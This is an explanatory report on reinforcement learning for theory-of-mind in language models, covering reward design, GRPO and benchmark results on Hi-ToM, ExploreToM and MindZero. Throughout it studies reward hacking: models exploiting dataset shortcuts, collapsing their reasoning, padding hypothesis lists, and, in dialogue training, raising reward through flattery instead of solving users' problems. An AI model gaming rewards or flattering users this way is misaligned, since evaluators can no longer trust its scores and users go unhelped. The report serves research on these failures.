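# Training dialogue models with theory-of-mind rewards: how it works and what the rewards measure

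## Theory of mind and reinforcement learning in language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and feelings to others, and to use them to explain or predict their behavior. Several research groups now try to train it into large language models using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A theory-of-mind reward is a score that should be high when the model has correctly inferred someone's mental state.

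A programming example from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is useful. *BASIS* uses the example to introduce its benchmark, a set of test cases in which a user's belief doesn't match the facts. A user runs a Python program, gets an error about a missing module, concludes that the package isn't on the machine, and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is there, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate collection of packages that doesn't include it. An assistant that just follows the request installs the package again, and the error comes back. An assistant that works out that the request is based on a mistaken belief will check which environment is active and switch to the right one.

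This is common, at least in programming. Ruan and colleagues annotated real conversations with coding agents and judged about 47% of the users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the task at hand. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Mostly they followed the instruction literally or only asked a clarifying question. The study was exploratory and relied on judgements about what users really needed, so the 47% is a rough figure, but even half that would be a big problem.

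### The Sally-Anne task and orders of belief

Psychologists' standard test of theory of mind in children is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith named in 1985. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally then comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for the marble.

The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is. To point to the basket, the child must also keep track of where Sally thinks it is. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child who knew nothing about minds would get the answer right just by reporting where the marble is. Like Sally, the Python user hasn't seen something that is true, in this case about the machine.

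Questions about belief can also be nested. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained and tested models on questions at five levels, from order zero to the fourth order. A zero-order question asks for a plain fact, such as where the marble is. A first-order question asks what one person thinks, and a second-order question asks what one person thinks another person thinks. For example, if Sally peeks through the window and sees Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, and Anne doesn't notice her, Sally thinks the marble is in the box (first order), while Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket (second order).

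### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model can answer such questions and still be a poor partner. In *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, was right 96.8% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have won it nearly every round, but it did about as well as a player choosing at random.

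The researchers measured this with regret, which is the points the best possible play would have earned minus the points the model earned, added up over the rounds. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, random play adds an average of 1 point of regret per round. Llama-2 70B averaged 0.97, but would have averaged 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions.

Riemer and colleagues call prediction literal theory of mind, and argue that most benchmarks test only that. The missing skill is functional theory of mind, which means using what one has inferred about another person to act well. They define it only by results, so a player can have it without any inner model of the opponent. The best player in their comparison, with 0.08 points of regret per round, was a simple table-based learning program with no language model in it. Since nobody would credit that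 program with insight into minds, good play is evidence of understanding only when a simple rule couldn't have produced it.

Researchers differ on where to draw the line between literal and applied theory of mind. *SimpleToM* (2024) counts predicting a character's behaviour as *applying* theory of mind, while Riemer and colleagues would count it as literal. The dataset consists of short everyday stories in which one character lacks some information. Language models tested on it showed a large gap between inferring a character's mental state and using it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the knowing-doing gap.

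The gap persists in models newer than Llama-2. In BASIS, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 on stating the user's belief in software tasks when asked directly. Its solutions scored 24 when the prompt asked it only to help the user, and 39 when the prompt told it to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them. A generic instruction to reason step by step raised the score only to 28, so most of the gain came from the instruction about the user rather than from longer reasoning. A judge model, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria, produced all of these scores. The instruction about the user did not help in every case, as Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with it on tasks about personal preferences.

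### The training loop

The fixes are prompting and training, and training runs in a loop. In reinforcement learning, a model learning from stories like Sally's is called the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset: the story, plus the question of where Sally will look.
2. The policy writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. One complete answer is a rollout. Because of the randomness, the same prompt gives different rollouts.
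3. A scoring procedure turns each rollout into a number, the reward. Here it might be 1 for "basket" and 0 for anything else.
4. An update adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

The loop then repeats. Lu and colleagues went through 3,200 questions twice, sampling 16 answers per question each time, for a total of about 100,000 answers.

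The update in step four has a simple core, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as a product of two things:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(answer | prompt)

Here π is the policy. The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this answer more likely. The advantage measures how much better the answer was than expected. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

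In the standard setup, prompts come from a fixed list, and nothing the model writes affects the next one. When a rollout is a whole dialogue, however, the model's second message affects the user's third. Unlike in a false-belief story about Sally, the model can then increase its reward by changing the user as well as by understanding them.

### Three kinds of training signal

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. It is closely related to reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both with a single formula. Each method adjusts the log-probability of some text, and a coefficient sets the direction and size of the adjustment. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward. That coefficient can be negative,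 so the model also learns from its own bad answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's preferences. The recipe became famous through OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. To build the reward model, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

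P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. Once trained, the reward model can grade any number of new answers without human raters.

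Verifiable rewards use a fixed rule instead of the learned model to score answers. A program compares the answer with a key or runs tests on code. Lu and colleagues used a verifiable reward for belief questions. It gave 2 points for matching the answer key and −2 for missing it, then added 1 point if the reasoning and the answer were between the correct tags and subtracted 1 if they were not.

### PPO and GRPO

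The training signal still has to be converted into an advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to discourage large policy changes in a single update. For language models, PPO usually estimates the advantage with a second large network, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

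That second network is expensive, and *DeepSeekMath* introduced a way to drop it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers the Sally question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Under the reward used by Lu and colleagues, the same answers would score 3, −1, −1, −1 if all four were correctly formatted. The advantages would be the same, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

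If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Rare successes count for more, so one right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9. Lambert notes that some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation because the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

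Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. The penalty limits how strongly training can optimize for the reward, which matters if the reward is slightly wrong.

### The hidden mental state

A theory-of-mind reward is always slightly wrong because nobody can directly check what a user believes. In math, by contrast, a program can check an answer, such as 77 for the sum of the primes below 20.

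Ruan and colleagues describe the inference in Bayesian terms. Leaving out the details of the user's situation, it comes to

P(belief | conversation) ∝ P(conversation | belief) × P(belief)

A guess about what the user believes is more credible if it explains what the user has said and done, and if it was plausible to begin with. A user who says "Reinstall the package" may think the package is missing, may think the installation is corrupt, or may have no theory and be trying the usual first fix. More conversation can narrow down the possibilities, but even a perfect reasoner ends up with probabilities, and the training loop has no record of what the user actually believed to compare them with.

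One solution is to invent the people whose beliefs the model has to infer. Sally thinks the marble is in the basket because the story's writer decided she does. In BASIS, a language model invented users' mistaken beliefs and the requests that follow from them. This makes the answer key exact, but it covers only the beliefs of invented people.

Every theory-of-mind reward scores a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that doesn't serve the goal. According to Lambert, over-optimization typically starts with the proxy and the true goal improving together, and then the proxy keeps rising while the true goal gets worse. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model can score very well on new examples, but the score is an imperfect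 measure of the goal.

Lambert thinks verifiable rewards in mathematics and code hold up well against this. It is much less clear that an answer key for beliefs would.

A model can guess the answer to a theory-of-mind story with a basket and a box about half the time, because there are only two likely answers, whereas it is unlikely to reach a sum of primes such as 77 without adding them up. GRPO gives every token in a rewarded rollout the same advantage, so muddled reasoning that happens to end in "basket" is reinforced as much as sound reasoning when "basket" is correct.

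Researchers have built theory-of-mind rewards on four main proxies, and each leaves a different way to score without understanding anyone.

- An answer key holds the correct reply to a question about a story. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that one crude rule, naming the object's location at the moment the outermost character in the question leaves the scene, scores 95% on Hi-ToM, a popular set of nested-belief questions.
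- Observed behaviour is what a person went on to say or do, which the model has to predict. Guessing what most people do in that situation could score well with no picture of this particular person.
- A judge's verdict is a grade from another language model, as in the training that Ruan and colleagues ran alongside their benchmark. Confident, sympathetic prose about a plausible feeling might earn a high grade whether or not the user has that feeling.
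- A simulated user's mood is a running score from a language model that plays a person with a set persona and hidden aims. Praise and easy agreement could lift the score while the person's problem stays exactly where it was.

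## Rewarding correct answers about what characters believe

The easiest way to score a model's judgments about mental states is to check its answers against a key. The model reads a story or a dialogue, writes out its reasoning and answers a question about what a character believes. The training program rewards it if the answer matches the key. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, and a script can generate any number of stories, questions and keys.

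The answer keys are usually right. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a story generator that records where everything is and who knows about it. The generator updates this record after every event and takes the answers directly from it, without using a language model. When the researchers checked 100 of its questions by hand, they agreed with 99% of the keys. Faulty keys are therefore rarely the reason this kind of training goes wrong, but a model can match a correct key without tracking anyone's beliefs.

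### The answer-match reward

Lu and colleagues scored each rollout +2 or −2 for its answer and +1 or −1 for its format. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong even if it matches the answer key, so the rollout earns −3. The scoring program finds the answer by pattern matching, because the keys are a word or two long and models tend to answer in full sentences.

Suppose one of four rollouts is right and earns 3, two are wrong and earn −1 each, and one has the wrong format and earns −3. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about 1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15, so training pushes the model away from bad formatting harder than from wrong answers. Once every rollout has the right format, the advantages depend only on which answers are correct.

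Other teams use different reward sizes. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) give 0.1 for correct format and 1 for a correct answer, while Zhong and colleagues give 1 for each. The choice hardly matters once the model has learned the format, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Zhong's team also tried scoring correct answers 2 and wrong ones −2, instead of 1 and 0, and the results were statistically identical.

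Much more importantly, none of these rewards depends on the text between the reasoning tags, so a model can write "hmm" there and still receive the full reward if it names the right container.

### Accuracy before and after training

Lu's team took most of its training questions from a script in *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The script generates stories about five characters and an object, such as a carrot in a red basket. Each character in turn moves the object to another container or leaves it alone, then walks out of the room. A story has one to three of these rounds, and in half of the stories characters also make false claims to each other about where the object is. For each story, the script generates five questions about where the object is, one at each order from zero to four.

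According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), each question has 15 answer choices, so a random guess is right about 6.7% of the time.

Lu and colleagues generated 3,000 questions, 600 for each order. They kept all the fourth-order questions for testing and trained on 2,000 of the others, plus 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. They left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because the correct answer is "yes" for 22% of that dataset and "no" for only 4%. A model that always answered "yes" would get about 85% of the yes/no questions right, and in preliminary runs this imbalance kept models from learning to reason correctly.

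They trained five versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of them, 7B-1M, has 7 billion parameters and accepts very long inputs. In the table, "Hi-ToM" means the original set of 600 questions, which covers all five orders, and "fourth order" means the 600 questions they kept for testing.

| Model | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after | Fourth order before | Fourth order after |
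|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.33% | 70.83% | 23.83% | 85.83% |
| 1.5B | 40.67% | 79.17% | 25.17% | 89.33% |
| 3B | 39.17% | 81.17% | 27.50% | 88.17% |
| 7B | 52.17% | 83.33% | 28.83% | 82.83% |
| 7B-1M | 40.67% | 84.50% | 17.83% | 94.50% |

These gains are large enough that even the smallest Qwen model, after training, beat GPT-4o, a far larger model that scored 69.00% on Hi-ToM and 46.17% on the fourth-order questions. The scores before training may be a little low because the untrained models got a different prompt, which asked for their reasoning in JSON, a structured data format that small models can get wrong. But the 7B models should have no trouble with JSON, and they also gained more than 30 points on Hi-ToM.

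None of these models had trained on fourth-order questions, yet four of the five did better on them (last column) than on Hi-ToM as a whole. This is surprising because fourth-order questions ought to be hard, even for people. When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models in 2023, accuracy generally fell as the order rose. Part of the problem was that GPT-4 tended to skip levels. It gave the same answer to the first- and second-order questions 72.4% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 30.9% of cases.

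### Reasoning collapse

In math, models trained with this kind of reward often write longer answers as they improve, but the smaller models in the study by Lu and colleagues wrote shorter ones. The 1.5B model's answers on Hi-ToM became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. The researchers call this reasoning collapse. The 0.5B and 1.5B models often repeated the final answer instead of reasoning, or echoed the structure of the prompt. The 7B models' answers stayed about the same length, and the 7B-1M model explicitly tracked what each character had seen, with occasional mistakes.

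This could happen if a small model makes a mistake somewhere in most long chains of reasoning. Rollouts where it goes straight to a likely container would be right more often, and training would make that habit more common, since the reward doesn't penalize it.

Length is a crude measure of reasoning. Lu's team also had GPT-4.1 grade the models' reasoning on fourth-order questions from 0 to 1, for logic and for accuracy about the story. The 7B-1M model's score rose from 0.515 to 0.717. The 3B model's score rose from 0.423 to 0.598 even though its answers had become shorter, so some of the text it dropped may have been padding.

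The researchers then gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which gets 30.5% of the fourth-order questions right by itself. With the 7B-1M model's reasoning, it got 91.83% right, or 77.33% when the researchers removed the conclusion. With the 3B model's reasoning, the figures were 76.17% and 55.83%. This suggests that the larger model's reasoning has substance beyond its conclusion. It isn't conclusive, because reasoning that ends with an answer such as "the red basket" will probably mention that answer before the last sentence.

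The same reward produced something like belief tracking in the 7B-1M model but almost no visible reasoning in the 1.5B model. Their fourth-order scores were only five points apart, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this difference. Supervised training on the bare answers also did about as well as reinforcement learning, which is another hint that these questions don't require the reasoning they were meant to test.

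### Auditing datasets for shortcuts

If models can skip the reasoning and still answer correctly, there should be simpler rules that produce those answers. Zhong and colleagues searched for such rules in eight theory-of-mind datasets.

They show a language model a small sample of questions with their answers, spread evenly over question types and belief orders, and ask it to suggest rules that might give the answers away. They turn each suggestion into a short program that does no learning, and run it on questions that were not in the sample. A rule counts as a shortcut if

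accuracy of the rule − baseline accuracy ≥ 0.2

and a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. The baseline is random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scores higher. They run the whole search three times.

The accuracy a rule needs in order to count depends on the type of question. It is 70% for yes/no questions with balanced answers and 27% for questions with 15 equally common options.

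The team also checks the wording of the answers. For a surface feature Z, such as the length of an option or how many words it shares with the story, they calculate its mutual information with Y, which is whether the option is correct:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

This measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y. Dividing it by the entropy of Y, which is the initial uncertainty, gives a score from 0 (the feature is useless) to 1 (the feature determines the answer). For example, if half of the options are correct, a feature that picks out the correct ones 75% of the time scores about 0.19, and one that does so 70% of the time scores about 0.12.

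Zhong's team averages this score over all the features and flags the dataset if the average is at least 0.15. A weakness of averaging is that it can hide a single bad feature. If one feature gave away the answer perfectly and the other nine were useless, the average would be 0.1 and the dataset would pass, so the audit relies on the rule search to catch that feature.

Four of the eight datasets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi (an older set of short Sally-Anne stories) and FANToM (conversations that people join and leave). The rules are very simple. In FANToM, if one of two options contains the words "does not provide", the other option is always correct. In ExploreToM, questions that ask for a room make up 58% of the data, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story gets 98% of them right. For the rest, naming the last container mentioned is correct 72% of the time. Together,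 these two rules answer 87% of the ExploreToM questions correctly.

Some of these rules are legitimate. One rule for ToMi is that if the question asks where the object "really" is, the answer is the last container it went into, which is the right way to answer a factual question. This shows that some of ToMi is easy, but not that its belief questions are broken. ExploreToM's last-container rule is more worrying because its answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

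The datasets that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. Zhong and colleagues conclude that belief questions about machine-written stories are easy to game because they often require only tracking where objects are and who has left, whereas questions about intentions require more. That seems plausible, but passing the audit only means that the search found no shortcuts. They say that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts this way, and they accept that some may remain in the datasets they cleared.

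### A one-line rule for Hi-ToM

Hi-ToM did worst of all. Its 95% rule, which is to name the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left, does even better on third- and fourth-order questions, where Zhong and colleagues report a score of 99%. Here is a short story of the same type:

> Noah, Hannah and Jack are in the hall. The carrot is in the basket. Noah leaves. Hannah moves the carrot to the envelope and leaves. Jack moves the carrot to the crate and leaves. Where does Noah think Hannah thinks Jack thinks the carrot is?

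The right answer is the basket. Noah left while the carrot was in the basket and all three of them could see it there. He doesn't know about the later moves, so he has no reason to think that Hannah thinks that Jack thinks it is anywhere else. The rule gives the same answer with much less reasoning. It ignores Hannah and Jack and uses only where the carrot was when Noah, the outermost character, left.

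Now suppose Hannah leaves first:

> Noah, Hannah and Jack are in the hall. The carrot is in the basket. Hannah leaves. Noah moves the carrot to the envelope and leaves. Jack moves the carrot to the crate and leaves. Where does Noah think Hannah thinks Jack thinks the carrot is?

Noah saw Hannah leave before he moved the carrot, so he knows that she still thinks it is in the basket and has no reason to think Jack believes otherwise. The right answer is still the basket, but the rule gives the envelope because the carrot was there when Noah left.

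In a story with one round and no false claims, the right answer is always the place where the object was when the first of the *named* characters left. Until then, all of them can see the object and one another. The outermost-character rule works if that character leaves first, or if nobody moves the object between the first named character's departure and the outermost character's.

This makes the 99% puzzling. The script that He and colleagues describe randomly chooses the names in the question and whether each character moves the object. If each character moves it half the time and never puts it back where it was, the rule as worded should get only about 43% of fourth-order questions right in one-round stories without false claims. Either the rule that Zhong's team programmed was better than its one-line description, or they tested it on questions that varied less than the script allows.

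The broader point still holds, because an even cruder rule works well on the hardest questions. The rule is to answer with the place where the object was when the first person left the room. It ignores the names in the question, and it is right in both stories above.

The rule does better on more deeply nested questions because they name more characters, so they are more likely to name the first person to leave. With five characters, a first-order question has a one in five chance of naming that person, while a fourth-order question names four characters and has a four in five chance. The rule can also be right by luck, if nobody moves the object between the first exit and the one that matters. Under the same assumptions as before, it should score about 39%, 61%, 78% and 90% on orders one to four.

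### Training on one belief order at a time

This makes an experiment by Sarangi and Salam look very different. They trained copies of the 7B Qwen2.5 model on 900 Hi-ToM questions each, limited to particular orders, and tested every copy on all four orders. The last two rows of the table show the two rules' calculated scores.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
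| Trained on order 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Trained on order 2 | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained on order 3 | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Trained on order 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Trained on orders 1 and 2 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| Trained on orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Trained on orders 1 to 4 | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |
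| Rule: outermost character's exit | 100% | 65% | 51% | 43% |
| Rule: first exit | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |

The untrained model mostly does worse as the questions get harder, but the model trained on orders 1 to 3 does better, scoring highest on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. Adding fourth-order questions to the training made no difference to that score. Sarangi and Salam argue that a model with real theory of mind should do worse with deeper nesting, so this one has probably learned a pattern in the story templates that becomes more reliable at higher orders.

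The first-exit rule is such a pattern. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scores within nine points of the rule's calculated score at every order. It also scores about 31 points lower than the untrained model on first-order questions, as one would expect if its answers no longer depended much on whom the question is about. The model trained only on first-order questions scores lower with each higher order, as it would if it used one character's exit and ignored the rest of the chain.

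This evidence is circumstantial. The calculation leaves out the longer stories and false claims that Hi-ToM also contains, and two different methods can get similar scores. The models' mistakes would be better evidence, because a model that relies on the first exit should name the first-exit container even when that is wrong.

The model trained on orders 1 to 3 is harder to explain. It beats the first-exit rule everywhere, by almost 35 points on first-order questions, so it must be using the names. It may have learned the correct rule, which depends on the first *named* character to leave, and fall back on the first exit when it fails to identify that character. That fallback is right more often at higher orders, which would be enough to make higher-order questions easier for the model.

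It is unclear whether following the correct rule counts as theory of mind. The rule always gives the right answer in the simple stories, and it is arguably a compressed version of the proper reasoning. But it only covers people leaving rooms, so it wouldn't help with the Python user who thinks a package is missing.

Other results are consistent with this. A model that Zhong and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. One question was about what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, but the model reasoned only about what Jack had seen. A crude rule could also explain why Lu's half-billion-parameter model got 86% on fourth-order questions but only 71% on Hi-ToM as a whole.

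Sarangi and Salam originally described their models as "hacking" the datasets. In the published version of the study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), they drop that word from the abstract and call the learned behavior "likely a form of narrow overfitting". Either description fits the belief-order results. As this report uses the terms, the behavior is closer to reward hacking, since the trained models do very well on new Hi-ToM questions.

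### Training on ExploreToM

To see how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained 3B and 7B models on ExploreToM alone and tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model reasons before it answers. In the second, it answers immediately and is rewarded only for accuracy.

| Training | 3B on ExploreToM | 3B on Hi-ToM | 7B on ExploreToM | 7B on Hi-ToM |
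|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every trained model scored above 93% on ExploreToM but got worse at Hi-ToM. The 3B models lost 6 to 7 points and the 7B models lost 8 to 10. Since this happened with all three methods, the data is a more likely cause than any one method.

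The ExploreToM scores are also misleading about which method to use. For the 7B model, reinforcement learning without reasoning comes first, supervised fine-tuning second and reinforcement learning with reasoning last. The order is reversed on OpenToM, which passed the audit, and reinforcement learning scores 89.1% with reasoning and 78.7% without. The gaps on ExploreToM are less than two points, so calling its ranking "inverted" may be too strong. But a team that chose its method by the ExploreToM scores would choose the one that scored worst on OpenToM.

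The same effect appears across model sizes. The 3B and 7B models score about the same on ExploreToM, but the 7B model does clearly better on OpenToM. The researchers suggest that a simple rule takes so little capacity to learn that a larger model has no advantage.

The reasoning also became less coherent after training on ExploreToM, with a judge model's rating of its logical consistency falling from 4.5 out of 10 to 1.0. Its faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, but only because a model that writes a few words has little opportunity to make anything up. After training with the same reward on OpenToM, logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3. So an answer-match reward can go along with better reasoning if the data doesn't let the model easily get the right answer without it.

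Training on ExploreToM can lower a model's score on Hi-ToM, possibly because the two datasets reward opposite habits. Naming the last container mentioned often gives the right answer in ExploreToM, while the answers to Hi-ToM's higher-order questions tend to come from early in a round. Sarangi and Salam's results are consistent with this explanation. Their ExploreToM-trained model scored 37.1% on Hi-ToM, down from 44.4%, and its largest drop was on fourth-order questions, from 34.2% to 22.5%.

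When Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ExploreToM, however, its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%. They used about 79,700 examples and balanced the types of story. Scores on ToMi were much better when more of the training stories had characters who knew different things, a feature that at least 78% of randomly generated stories don't have. But the mix of stories can't fully explain the difference, because Sarangi and Salam chose their ExploreToM questions so that 70% required theory of mind, and their model still got worse. They used only 900 training questions and a different model, either of which could matter. For now, it seems that training on ExploreToM sometimes, but not always, damages performance elsewhere.

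### Using tests as training data

Zhong and colleagues don't blame the people who made the datasets that failed. These datasets were mainly meant for evaluation, where a shortcut does less harm. A model that has never trained on Hi-ToM is not especially likely to favor the first exit. When building Hi-ToM, He and colleagues even removed an obvious shortcut found in earlier datasets, where the right answer was always one of the last two containers, by spreading the answers over the whole story. But during training, a model tries thousands of answers and is rewarded for whatever works, so a pattern that no untrained model would happen to use can become the easiest way to earn the reward.

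This defense works less well for ExploreToM, because Sclar and colleagues offer it as training data as well as a test. They argue that earlier benchmarks are unsuitable for training because models overfit to their story structures. They are right about this, but by the standard of Zhong's audit, their own dataset has a similar problem.

Another option is to change the reward. Zhong and colleagues tried adding a point if the model correctly labels, at every level of the question, whose mind it is about and what that person is thinking about. The extra point is meant to discourage the common mistake of mixing up the characters in a nested question. Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. These gains are small, and the model can earn the extra point without much insight into the characters, since it can often copy their names from the question.

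A stricter reward would check what each character believes at each step of the story. This should be feasible for generated stories, because the programs behind Hi-ToM and ExploreToM already track those beliefs to produce the answer key. It would at least stop rewarding models for using the first-exit rule. But it requires a complete record of who saw what, which real conversations lack.

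## Rewarding predictions and explanations of what a person does

Real conversations show what people said and did, but they don't come with a record of what each person believed. A reward can be based on how well a guess about someone's goal fits what they said and did, so nobody has to label the goal. If the guess is right, the person should act like someone with that goal.

A model can earn the reward by explaining actions it has already seen a person take, or by predicting what the person will do next.

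### The MindZero reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, reward explanations. Their model watches someone carry out a task, such as setting a table, and keeps guessing what the person is trying to do so that a helper can join in. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads a description or picture of the scene and everything the person has done so far.
2. It writes a list of hypotheses about the person's goal or beliefs, with a probability for each. The probabilities add up to 1.
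3. An estimator works out how likely the observed actions would be if each hypothesis were true. In a simple grid world, the estimator is a planning program. In a simulated household, it is Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model than the ones in training.
4. Each hypothesis also gets a prior, which is its plausibility before anyone has acted. The grid world treats all goals as equally plausible. In the household, the large language model gives a low prior to odd goals such as putting food in the dishwasher.
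5. The training program combines these numbers into a reward, and GRPO compares 32 such lists for the same scene.

If q is the probability that the model states for hypothesis m, the reward is

R = Σ q log [ P(actions | m) × P(m) ] − Σ q log q

The first sum is high when the model puts most of its probability on hypotheses that are plausible and fit the actions. The second part is the entropy of the model's stated probabilities, which is high when they are spread out.

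Suppose the person in the grid world has taken a few steps toward a red block. Hypothesis A is that they want to put the red block next to the blue one, and hypothesis B is that they want to join the green and yellow blocks. Each has a prior of 0.5. The planner estimates the probability of these steps as 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. The table shows the model's reward for different stated probabilities, calculated with natural logarithms.

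| Stated probability of A and B | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 5/6 and 1/6 | −1.20 | −1.65 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −1.26 | −1.87 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.50 | −2.19 |

The best answer is 5/6 and 1/6, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) for A. This is no coincidence, because the formula can be rearranged as

R = log Σ P(actions | m) P(m) − KL(stated probabilities ‖ Bayesian posterior)

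The first part depends only on which hypotheses are on the list. Here it is log 0.3, or −1.20. The second part is the gap between the stated probabilities and the correct ones, which is zero only if they match. So the model can raise its reward by listing better hypotheses or by stating more accurate probabilities.

That is an advantage over an answer key, which gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a justified belief. It also makes the reward depend directly on the hypotheses. By contrast, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write an if-then rule connecting a character's belief to their next action before answering a question. The reward depends only on the rule's format and the answer, so a correctly formatted but false rule followed by the right answer gets the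 full reward.

The last column of the table shows why the entropy term matters. Without it, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the leading hypothesis, however weak the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the term, their household helper sped people up by only 5.2%, compared with 19.1% for the full method. When they allowed only one hypothesis, the speedup was 10.3%.

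The formula works only if the hypotheses on the list are all different. If the model could list A twice, at 0.5 each, it would earn log 0.5, or −0.69, which is more than any honest answer earns in the example. A training program therefore has to merge or reject duplicates.

The model can also exploit the reward by writing a goal so broad that everything fits it. If it says the person wants every item in the kitchen, whatever they pick up next is consistent with that goal. The prior is meant to prevent this by giving low probability to goals people are unlikely to have, such as setting a table with a remote control. Removing the prior lowered the speedup only from 19.1% to 17.0%, so either this exploit was not very common or it did little to make the help worse.

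### Questions, assistance and a human study

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on two-choice questions about what a person wants or believes, and on live assistance. They measured the assistance by speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time they need with the helper, minus 1. At a speedup of 25%, a task that takes the person 100 steps alone takes 80 with the helper.

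| Setting and model | Questions before | Questions after | Speedup before | Speedup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7% | 95.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% |
| Grid world, Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 92.3% | −0.1% | 24.5% |
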